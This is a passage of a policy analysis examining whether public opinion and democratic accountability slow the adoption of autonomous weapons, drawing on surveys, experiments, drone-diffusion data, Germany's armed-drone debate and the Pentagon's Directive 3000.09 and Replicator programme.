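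General enthusiasm for AI predicted approval of the autonomous weapon much more strongly than moral objections predicted disapproval. A difference of one standard deviation (a typical gap between respondents) in how beneficial people thought AI was for society was associated with 0.74 points more approval, while the same difference in principled opposition was associated with only 0.17 points less. This is a correlation from a single survey, so it doesn't show that enthusiasm for AI makes people accept weapons. But it suggests that the politics of autonomous weapons could shift for reasons unrelated to war, such as changing views of AI in general.

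The averages probably overstate support for the weapons a little, because they exclude people who said they could not judge military AI, and those people tended to object more on principle. In France, 28.5% said they could not judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China.

The first premise of the handicap claim also requires leaders to object to autonomous weapons less than the public does, and the thin evidence on this doesn't show a wide gap. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that about 55% opposed the weapons. So did most of the military personnel in her sample, she wrote on the academic blog Duck of Minerva (2016). *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that surveys of American local officials and of AI researchers also found signs of aversion. None of these groups decides what the Pentagon buys, but if soldiers share the public's dislike,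 a democracy might hesitate even if its voters had no say.

### Can polls in Russia and China be trusted?

The Chinese and Russian figures deserve less confidence than the American ones. Ipsos warns that its samples in both countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It interviewed only about 500 people in Russia, which gives a margin of error of about five points. People in both countries may also avoid answers that could get them into trouble. In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Chinese respondents rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at an average of 6.17 out of 7, while Americans rated their trust in the United States at 4.64. Either patriotism or caution about answering candidly could explain that gap.

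Caution can't explain everything, though. In 2018 Russia blocked the start of treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, yet 59% of Russian respondents told Ipsos they opposed such weapons. Chinese opposition rose by 24 points between the first two polls, far more than sampling error would produce. In April 2018, between those polls, China said at the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, though not on their development. That may have made opposition a safe answer. Or few respondents may have had a settled view, and a slightly revised question may have changed their answers.

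China's results in 2026 look less unusual next to Taiwan's. People in Taiwan, a democracy that China threatens to absorb, approved of the autonomous defence system about as much as people in China did. Both publics also expected more benefit from AI than any of the Western publics did. Jungherr and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and that differences in attitudes such as optimism about AI and readiness to use force accounted for roughly half of that 5%. They warn that comparisons of national averages are approximate, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

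Experiments are more trustworthy than simple polls in countries where people may shade their answers. If everyone shades their answers in the same direction, the averages will be wrong, but the difference between two randomly chosen groups can still be right. For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, but information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary by their institute, the Peace Research Center Prague. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

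RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation finished in 2023, reports an experiment in which robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The result for robotic weapons doesn't seem to fit some theories that casualty-averse voters will more readily support wars fought with robots, although those theories are about democracies.

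### How far opposition bends

Carpenter's 2013 survey measured opposition to autonomous weapons without giving people a scenario. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested how much of that opposition remained when people were given one. He gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking the same question, so any difference between the groups could be attributed to the information. In an experiment about developing the weapons, people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them were significantly more willing for the United States to do so. A second experiment, about using the weapons, varied whether they were more effective than the alternatives and whether they would protect American troops. People were much more willing to use them when they protected troops.

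Carpenter objected that this was not the way to measure the public conscience. The phrase has legal weight because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners argue that autonomous weapons violate it. In his reply on Duck of Minerva, Horowitz said he had wanted to test the scope of the opposition, and that if it had held up even in these favourable scenarios, the case for a deeply held public objection would have been especially strong. He agreed that further research should try moral and humanitarian arguments on both sides. His experiment shows that support can be raised, but not how far a well-publicised accident could lower it.

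Films may contribute to the opposition. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among heavy viewers, the link was stronger when the survey first reminded them of the films. People who like such films may differ in other ways, so the films may not be the cause. But the reminder was part of an experiment, and its effect suggests that some answers depend on whether respondents picture something like the Terminator or a ship's gun.

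The most revealing experiment is in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, because it made people choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they presented 999 Americans with a fictional UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. Intelligence had located a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander could strike it with a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. Either would keep the UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents.

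The survey randomly assigned respondents to five groups. The first got no further information, and only 7% of them chose the autonomous drone. The second was told that both drones had the same risk of misidentifying civilians, which roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous one. The third was told that the remotely controlled drone was modestly riskier, and the odds were about ten times those in the second group. The fourth was told that the remotely controlled drone was much riskier, but the further increase in support was not statistically significant. Applying the published odds ratios to the 7% baseline gives support of roughly 13%, 61% and 66% in the second, third and fourth groups.

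The fifth group, like the second, read that the risks were equal, but was also told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful killings. This added assurance made no significant difference. In a separate survey, 57% of respondents said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but people who believed this were no less likely to choose one. Worries about human dignity were only weakly linked to opposition. These findings are a problem for campaigners who argue from accountability or dignity, since the public seems to care more about whether the weapon hits the right people.

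Most people assume that an autonomous drone would be more likely to misidentify targets. A further 300 Americans, who saw the scenario without any figures, put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remotely controlled one. Such beliefs could change if the technology improved and people heard about it, though armies have an obvious interest in claiming low error rates. Some resistance would probably remain, because respondents who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, and about a third preferred the pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians.

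The scenario also gave people an easy way to avoid autonomy, because the piloted drone protected the troops just as well. Heavy jamming would rule out the piloted drone. The choice might then be between using an autonomous drone, sending soldiers, and not attacking, and Horowitz's results suggest that many more people would choose the autonomous drone if it spared their own troops. Overall, the experiments support a weaker version of the first premise, that publics start out against autonomous weapons but their opposition tends to shrink under the conditions in which an army would most want them.

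The effect of rivals seems to have lasted as AI has become more familiar. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study by Matthew DiGiuseppe, Katrin Paula and Tobias Rommel, revisited this effect with 2,500 Americans. Jungherr and colleagues cite the study among research linking a competitor's behaviour to greater support. In Jungherr and colleagues' own survey, people who thought AI more dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country must have.

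### Opinions and votes

A government can face almost no electoral pressure over a weapon that most voters oppose. Suppose that three-quarters of voters oppose the weapon and the rest support it, but only 2% of voters would switch parties over it, split in the same proportion. A government that buys the weapon would lose 1.5% of the vote and gain 0.5%. Its net loss would be one percentage point, despite a 50-point margin against the weapon in the polls, and a small change in petrol prices could have a larger effect.

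Americans don't seem to be paying enough attention for the issue to decide many votes. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, although it was in the headlines that week, and only 12% had heard a lot. A quarter did not know whom to trust on decisions about AI. Views like these could become firmer after a disaster, and politicians may act early in anticipation. Two studies, neither about autonomous weapons, offer some evidence that public opinion influences decision-makers without an election. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia (2022) found that seeing polling data changed politicians' views on an international issue, and Erik Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force.

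Campaigners have used polls to press governments for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2019, Human Rights Watch publicised a survey of ten European countries in which almost three in four respondents wanted their governments to work for a ban treaty, and its campaign coordinator called a ban "politically savvy". After the next Ipsos poll, she said that public concern was a signal to leaders "to act now", according to Human Rights Watch. Leaders of the main military powers did not act. In late 2018, when 74% of South Koreans and 52% of Americans opposed the weapons, both governments refused to support negotiations on a treaty. Russia, whose government faces little pressure from voters, also refused.

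This is only partial evidence against the second premise, because a government could reject a treaty banning autonomous weapons and still buy them slowly for fear of a scandal. The Anthropic case is a little closer to an actual decision about military AI. In an ITIF survey of Americans, 47% said penalising the company would be government overreach, while 29% said it would be necessary for national security. The Pentagon penalised it anyway within about a week.

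### Germany's armed drones

Germany is the strongest case of a government yielding. Its parliament had been arguing about armed drones since at least 2013. In June 2018 the Bundestag's budget committee approved a lease of five Heron TPs, large Israeli drones that can carry missiles, but did not fund the weapons. The governing parties, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, had agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions before deciding whether to arm the drones.

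Germany's defence ministry held public discussions in 2020 and concluded that the drones should be armed. In December, the Social Democrats refused to support this. Their co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing with a joystick was extremely thin, and the party wanted more debate. Its defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, disagreed and resigned from that role. The plan stopped because it lacked the party's votes in parliament.

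This was public accountability, since elected politicians used parliament's control of money to block a weapon that the defence ministry wanted. It is less clear that pressure from voters led them to do so. The party faced an election in nine months and had members with strong feelings about peace, but its leaders may also have acted on their own convictions. Research on attitudes to drone strikes offers little help in deciding between these explanations because it has focused mainly on Americans (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*).

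The Social Democrats changed their position before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, although people often credit the reversal to the invasion. They won the 2021 election, and their coalition agreement with the Greens and the Free Democrats that November promised to allow armed drones, under binding and transparent conditions, to protect soldiers abroad. The same agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons entirely outside human control and called for an international ban on them. The coalition had planned to carry out its promises over four years, but the invasion made buying armed drones urgent. Three days after it began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz included armed Herons in his plans for rebuilding the military, and the budget committee approved the weapons in early April.

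The refusal therefore lasted 16 months and probably did little direct military harm. Germany's Heron TPs first flew in German airspace only in May 2024, two years after parliament agreed to arm them. Earlier approval would have helped only if the ministry could have sent armed drones straight to a mission abroad. That might have mattered in Mali, where German troops served until the end of 2023. Counted from 2013, the delay was about nine years and covered much of Germany's time in Afghanistan, where its forces flew an older, unarmed Heron. Some patrols there may have lacked protection that an armed drone could have given. Those risks fell on soldiers in wars of choice, and a few armed drones seem unlikely to have changed the outcome of either mission.

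Germany then bought weapons closer to autonomy. In 2025 it ordered strike drones for trials from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark, and larger contracts followed in 2026. These drones fly into their targets and explode. Their makers advertise software that can keep a drone on course when jamming cuts its link to the operator, while a person still approves the attack. The Social Democrats, who had hesitated over putting missiles on five piloted aircraft, helped to buy these drones in quantity. They were in government throughout, first as the senior partner and then as the junior one.

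The German case supports the second premise only for a government that doesn't feel directly threatened, and only for remotely piloted drones. It also shows that a delay can outlast the objection that caused it. Parliament could change its mind in weeks, but crews still had to train and regulators had to clear the aircraft to fly. If Germany had put off buying the aircraft as well as the missiles, it would have started that work only in 2022.

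## Do cross-country data show democracies lagging?

Germany's caution about armed drones may have more to do with German politics than with democracy in general. Comparisons of many countries give little support to the claim that public accountability handicaps democracies. The first three countries with armed drones were all democracies, and over the past two centuries democracies have adopted new weapons about as quickly as other states of similar wealth and power. Non-democracies acquired armed drones at a higher rate after 2010, but mainly because China began selling them. Almost all of this evidence concerns weapons that a person aims rather than autonomous ones.

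### Who got armed drones

*Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2017) introduced the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries got the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. If accountability steadily discouraged adoption as countries became more democratic, full democracies should have been the least likely to develop these programmes.

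*Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. The two studies' results differ somewhat for the earlier years, perhaps because one treats mixed regimes as a separate group and the other compares democracies with all other countries.

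Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Most of the 34 countries that Sauer and Schörnig counted as having medium or heavy drones at about that time must therefore have had only unarmed ones. Another 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. In those years non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire them, according to the full article, which Majalla republished, and more than four times as likely to pursue them, ThePrint reported. These ratios are large but rest on few cases, since 18 new owners among roughly 190 countries in nine years is about 1% of countries a year.

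### Why a new seller is not a democratic brake

Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies. We can infer little about voters from this, because a new seller can put non-democracies ahead without any change in demand. Suppose ten democracies and ten non-democracies all want armed drones equally, and the only seller supplies two friendly democracies. If a second seller then supplies eight of the non-democracies, the non-democracies lead by eight to two, even though no voter has objected.

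The timing also suggests that supply mattered. Democratic leaders answered to voters both before and after 2011, so accountability alone cannot explain why a gap opened then. The gap in acquiring drones was also about twice the gap in pursuing them, as one would expect if democracies had more trouble finding a seller, though the comparison is rough because the two ratios may come from separate models. But supply could also have hidden an earlier difference in demand. Some autocrats may have wanted armed drones before 2011 and found nobody willing to sell, so the lack of a gap in that period doesn't rule out that autocrats wanted them more than democracies did.

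American sales were scarce largely because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987 that now has 35 members and aims to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. EU Nonproliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems* explains that the founders included drones because they expected them to be another way of delivering such weapons. Members are supposed to refuse most exports of systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. China is not a member and says its export models fall just below the limits.

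Horowitz and Schwartz wrote in Good Authority that by 2018 the United States had approved sales of armed drones only to Britain, Italy and France. The Obama administration refused requests from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq for armed or advanced unarmed drones, and all three then bought armed ones from China.

The country holding back supply was itself a democracy, which complicates the argument. In 2015 the United States began requiring drone buyers to follow international law and not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. If officials wrote those conditions because they feared Congress and the press, then accountability in one democracy delayed adoption in others. People who make the handicap claim rarely mention this possibility.

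It probably explains only a small part of the gap, though. The main obstacle was a rule about missiles that American officials had accepted long before the debate over drone strikes. In July 2020, the first Trump administration reinterpreted the rule to loosen restrictions on drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour. The rule had never limited how many armed drones the United States could build for itself.

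### Delays that supply does not explain

Several European democracies had suitable aircraft but left them unarmed for years. The dates here come from *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list by the British campaign group Drone Wars, updated in November 2026. France began flying unarmed Reapers in 2014 and started arming them in late 2019. It carried out its first strike, in Mali, two days after the first test launch. Italy won American approval for armed Reapers in 2015 but had none in operation until late 2023, because of budget problems and political opposition. Spain received its first unarmed Reaper in December 2019 and agreed in November 2023 to buy missiles.

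These cases and Germany's are the best cross-country evidence that public objections can affect decisions about weapons. But Drone Wars attributes only the German and Italian delays to politics, and in Italy money mattered too. In the Netherlands, parliament voted to arm the country's Reapers in April 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cabinet agreed in May 2023. The defence ministry confirmed that they were flying with weapons only in August 2026, so most of the wait came after politicians had approved the decision.

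Democracies under greater threat are missing from the list for other reasons. India spent more than a decade developing a large armed drone before giving up in January 2024. It then signed a contract for American ones, with delivery expected in 2029, but a trade dispute has since put the deal in doubt. Taiwan's own design had crashes in testing, and the American drones now arriving there appear to be unarmed. Such countries also have less to gain from large armed drones, which are slow and easy for a modern air force to shoot down.

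Counting the countries that own armed drones also exaggerates what some autocracies gained. Iraq bought at least four Chinese CH-4 drones, but an American military report in 2019 suggested that only one still worked. Jordan was unhappy with its six and put them up for sale. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs mainly for prestige, according to Drone Wars. This fits the 2022 study, which also found that status-seeking states are more likely to pursue armed drones.

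That study's data end in 2019, so they miss most of the spread of armed drones, and the gap may have narrowed since. Turkey is now the main exporter and has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021. It has been willing to sell to democracies such as Poland, Romania and Croatia as well as to the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso. Drone Wars now lists 54 owners. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018.

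### Two centuries of older weapons

If voters slow the adoption of new weapons in general, the effect should show up in rifles and tanks as well as drones. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each state began to use 29 kinds of weapon, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, not counting prototypes. For each weapon, it measures the lag between first use anywhere and first use in a given country. Germany, for example, adopted recoilless artillery six years after France.

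They then tested whether five country characteristics were associated with shorter lags, using 1,064 pairs of countries and weapons. The table shows how many years sooner countries with each characteristic adopted a weapon. The second column adjusts for the other four characteristics. The third also adjusts for each country's usual speed, so it largely compares a country with itself at different times.

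| Characteristic | Alone | With the other four | Within the same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 4.45 | 1.28 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |
| At war within ten years of the invention | 4.67 | 2.80 | 2.49 |
| A neighbour adopted within ten years | 7.01 | 3.86 | 3.20 |
| Income per person above the median | 6.31 | 4.45 | −0.34 (not significant) |
| Material capabilities above the median | 7.31 | 4.68 | 1.09 (not significant) |

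In Hariri and Wingender's data, democracies adopted weapons more than four years sooner than other states, but most of that lead disappears in the second column of their results. They think this is because democracies tended to be richer and closer to Western Europe, where much of the new technology came from. In the third column, democracy no longer mattered, but being at war and having a better-armed neighbour still did.

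The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lag of a year or two, which could matter a great deal for software. The margin of error in the last column runs from democracies adopting about three years later to adopting nearly three years sooner.

The sample also leaves out countries that never adopted a given weapon, so a democracy that refused one altogether would not show up as lagging. The regression excludes armed drones because they are still spreading. The dataset has no naval weapons or missile defences, where autonomy has the longest history. A later version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies and adds ballistic missiles.

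### Military AI in 25 countries

*The Very Long Game*, a book of case studies, compares military AI in 25 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine. A research group in Hamburg coordinated it with funding from the German defence ministry. Science|Business' *Militaries are still waiting for the AI revolution* (2024) reports that democracies are not necessarily slower, because Russia and China face many of the same problems in using the technology. Heiko Borchert, one of the book's editors, doubts that China's access to data about its own population gives it better military AI, because a system trained only on Chinese data might do badly against anyone else.

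Almost every country in the book uses AI to assist people rather than replace them. Ukraine, a democracy at war, is the notable exception because it wants more autonomous machines. Iran and South Korea have very different governments, but both see uncrewed systems as a way to cope with a shrinking pool of recruits. The case studies also showed no link between how digital a country's public services were and how far its armed forces had adopted AI.

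These descriptions by specialists don't score countries on a common scale, so they can't show that one country is two years ahead of another. They can undermine the idea that an autocrat simply orders AI into service. They also date from late 2023 and early 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. A yearly record of which countries have fielded autonomous weapons, and how many, would be a better test, but none of the studies in this section has one.

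### Do democracies win more wars?

An older dispute bears on whether states that adopt weapons late lose military advantage. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that democracies win more often because their leaders, fearing voters, start wars they expect to win, and because their soldiers fight better. Desch replied that many of the wars in the data were poor tests, for example because one side was far stronger or democracies fought alongside autocracies. Without those wars, he found that regime type hardly mattered. In 2004 Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long looked at individual battles and found that democracy's apparent advantage disappeared once they accounted for education and skills, relations between soldiers and civilians, and culture.

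Hariri and Wingender's data suggest that weapons account for some of democracies' advantage in winning wars. In 103 wars between 1816 and 2007, attackers with more advanced arms than their target won 89% of the time, while attackers with less advanced arms won 50%. With differences in arms taken into account, a democracy attacking an autocracy was only about 12 or 13 percentage points more likely to win than an attacker of the same regime type as its target, a barely significant result. Attackers that adopted more new weapons than their target during the war also did better. These are correlations, but they give some support to the premise that adopting weapons late puts a country at a disadvantage. They also make it harder to argue that accountability has usually made democracies late, since the democracies in these wars tended to be the better-armed side.

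### Threats to inference

The biggest problem is that the data use piloted drones as a proxy for autonomous weapons. If voters delay the adoption only of weapons that choose their own targets, data on piloted drones would not show it.

Governments keep some programmes secret, and autocracies probably hide more of them than democracies do. Programmes missing from the data would make autocracies look slower than they are. Horowitz and Schwartz counted Uzbekistan among the owners of armed drones in 2018, but its government revealed a fleet only in November 2023, according to Drone Wars. Democracies also keep secrets. Israeli officials first admitted to drone strikes in July 2022, although Palestinians had been reporting them since 2004.

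Regime type is also correlated with other things that affect adoption, as the shrinking democratic lead in the table shows. The same problem would arise if China were the first to field large swarms. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 32,200 in the United States, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. A Chinese lead in swarms might come from that manufacturing base rather than from the absence of elections.

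Causation can also run from weapons to regime type. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, found that the rapid spread of weapons useful for repression has impeded democratisation around the world. In a later paper, they found that the start of a protest movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by 15 percentage points in autocracies with less advanced arms, but had little effect in better-armed ones. Well-armed autocracies are therefore more likely to remain autocracies, which makes autocracies as a group look like better adopters than they otherwise would.

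Very few countries are at the frontier of autonomous weapons. Suppose there were three democracies and three autocracies, and all three autocracies adopted first. The two groups can be ordered in 20 ways, so if regime type made no difference, this would happen 5% of the time, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the fastest democracy then overtook the slowest autocracy, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the autocracies would rise to 10%. With so few cases, even a large handicap could be impossible to detect by counting countries.

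## How much of the Pentagon's delay comes from public accountability?

The Pentagon's delays, which are unusually well documented, come mostly from immature technology, the department's own rules and habits, and a shortage of factories. Public accountability adds to them, chiefly because members of Congress protect old weapons and the jobs that depend on them. Objections to machines that kill seem to have caused much less delay.

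### Eight barriers

Steckler served as an Army aviation officer and worked in the Senate before he wrote his paper on military AI. He interviewed Pentagon officials, people in the defence industry and others with experience on the ground in Ukraine. The table sorts the eight barriers he identifies by whether the delay each one causes would remain without public accountability. The last column gives a second cause that someone could reasonably emphasise.

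| Barrier | Main cause of delay | Arguably also |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Technology | Bureaucracy |
| Cultural inertia | Bureaucracy | – |
| Bureaucratic processes | Bureaucracy | Accountability |
| Political obstacles | Accountability | Industry |
| Industrial challenges | Industry | Accountability |
| Testing and evaluation | Technology | Accountability |
| Integration into units | Bureaucracy | Technology |
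| Oversight of each mission | Accountability | Bureaucracy |

Any government would face the technical problems. A small drone can carry only a small computer, and the best object-detection software it can run performs about 30% worse than the versions researchers use in the lab. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Fixing one fault can also create another. When engineers trained self-driving cars on crash data, the cars swerved so aggressively that they crashed more. But some of the technical problems have administrative causes. An Army project manager said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape" for training AI, because it was unlabelled and scattered.

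Steckler's main example of cultural inertia involves remotely piloted drones, so it is evidence of how the Army absorbs new machines, not of its attitudes to autonomy. In Iraq in 2006, one brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, which its commander said raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army still kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and was publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing the programme's end.

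Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its dogged commitment to the idea. He blames a promotion system that rewards people who report success, and the lack of any channel for junior leaders to report failure. Talmadge describes a similar silence in the armies of dictators who fear coups, so bad news can be suppressed in democracies as well as autocracies. More outside scrutiny might have ended the Shadow programme sooner.

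Public accountability more plausibly explains part of the bureaucratic barrier. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, and Congress became involved during that time. Each cost overrun or failed weapon has led to new rules, and enforcing them across such a large organisation has produced a culture that puts compliance above everything else. Some of those rules exist because legislators wanted to stop waste. But a defence ministry that answered only to a dictator would also need rules against waste and theft, and might need more of them if no newspaper could report the theft. Concentrating power in one office doesn't guarantee speed either. A single office has run the F-35 fighter programme for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since 2001, but the programme has had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

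Accountability is clearly one of the political obstacles, but seldom in the way the handicap claim suggests. The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a drone that Northrop Grumman lobbied to keep, and spend the money on one that would cope better with jamming. Congressional appropriations committees have repeatedly blocked it. Members of both parties also defended the Littoral Combat Ship, a warship with decades of technical trouble, because building it employed thousands of people. These politicians were answering to voters who wanted jobs. Steckler predicts that campaign groups such as Amnesty International will stir up opposition to "killer robots" in the future.

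Congress also slows the Pentagon down by demanding detailed accounts of spending. When Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, went to a House subcommittee to discuss funding for the new organisation, members wanted a line-by-line account. He left feeling that he had been "punched in the face for 30 minutes". He needed room to experiment, and experiments are hard to itemise in advance. Budget fights can also hold up funding, a problem that few autocrats have. In 2025 the longest government shutdown in American history delayed money for various defence contracts.

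The industrial barrier comes mainly from China's dominance of manufacturing. Chinese companies make 90% of the drones on the US commercial market, and one manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American law limits Chinese components in weapons. An unaccountable American government would probably also avoid relying on an enemy's parts. But it might have cheaper labour. Russia has coerced young African women into assembling drones, and a government that answers to courts and the press would find that harder.

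The Pentagon fielded one simple weapon quickly under the same Congress, courts and press. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in combat against Iran. LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed, which in its basic form flies to coordinates that people chose beforehand, so its quick arrival is evidence of fast production more than of fast progress towards autonomy.

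Testing is harder to classify. Congress requires the Pentagon to test weapons under realistic combat conditions, and RAND found that testing and evaluation account for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. In 2011 the Navy received an urgent request for an uncrewed helicopter. It signed a contract for the Fire Scout in 2012, and the helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to get rid of it in 2024. Most of the wait for clearance came from development work and safety assessments that any careful navy would want. The law does set a minimum level of testing that a defense secretary in a hurry cannot openly abandon, even though the Pentagon severely cut its testing office in 2025.

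Integration means training units to use a new system and giving them reasons to trust it. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. Neither voters nor judges caused this delay, and the captain may well have been right to wait.

The last barrier Steckler lists is the human approval that each mission needs. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Fear of a scandal over dead civilians probably lengthened those waits, which is why the table lists accountability first. But commanders also had military and legal reasons for caution. Civilian deaths can turn a population against an army, and the laws of war bind soldiers even without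 public scrutiny. The waits also affect how an army uses a weapon more than when it gets one, and Hegseth can shorten many of them by changing the rules of engagement.

Accountability is the main cause of two barriers in the table and a possible cause of three more, but that doesn't mean it causes a quarter of the delay. Suppose a new drone needs four years of software work and three years of factory building, done at the same time, followed by two years of testing and training. Ordinary units get it after six years. If Congress delays the factory money by a year, the factory and the software are ready together, and the drone still arrives on time. If Congress delays the money by three years, the drone arrives two years late. Accountability therefore matters most where the technology is already good and the factories exist. For small autonomous drones, neither condition holds yet in the United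 States.

Steckler thinks that a total war with a country such as China would remove most of the barriers, because political will would speed up reviews and research. Technical and industrial problems would take longer to solve. If he is right, an emergency would quickly remove much of the delay that accountability causes. But he warns that by then it might be too late to build the factories and retrain the force.

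### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase Steckler considers loose by design. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

A weapon that will choose its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

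The exemptions are broad. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need the review. Neither do supervised weapons, including the Navy's automatic guns, that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks. The 2023 version added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Systems that use jamming or other non-lethal means against equipment are also exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

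There is no public record of the review ever blocking a weapon. This is weak evidence that the review does not slow adoption, because the Pentagon does not routinely publish what it has reviewed. The public record would not show a quiet refusal, or a decision to keep a person in the loop just to avoid the paperwork. Some American designs do have a human approval step that would be easy to remove.

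Any delay from the directive is mostly bureaucracy by the test used for the table, because everyone on the review panel works for the secretary, who can rewrite the directive. Public accountability contributes indirectly, because Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A secretary who dropped the review would therefore have to explain why.

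The Trump administration has kept the directive, unlike most of the AI policies it inherited from Joe Biden, but in June 2026 it ordered an update by September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. That confusion could itself slow a programme if its managers don't know whether it needs a review.

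### Replicator

Replicator, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched in August 2023, is the clearest recent test of whether the Pentagon can move quickly. Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems for several domains of war within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that Replicator had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, that is less than half the minimum target.

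Most of the weapons that arrived were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Switchblades are also not very autonomous. They are small weapons that circle until an operator picks a target and then dive into it. Because the operator selects the target, they wouldn't have needed the senior review in Directive 3000.09, so the directive is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

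Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason for the poor result. Hicks had decided to use the armed services' existing money instead of seeking a separate budget line, saying this would deliver faster without "new bureaucracy". The services then insisted on their existing types of contract. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft, and some of them may have lacked the technical expertise. Two offices split responsibility for the Switchblade, one handling the aircraft and the other its munition. American factories could not have built drones in large numbers anyway, and the units that received them got no guidance on how to fight with them. Three months into the programme, Bajak (2023) was already describing immense technological and personnel challenges in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.

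Hicks probably went through the services partly because asking Congress for a new budget line would have taken too long, since the normal budget cycle can take a couple of years. That gives the handicap claim some support, but it makes Congress at most an indirect cause of the delays that the officials described. Those delays began after Hicks had found a way around Congress, inside a department where she was the second most powerful person.

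### The push of 2026

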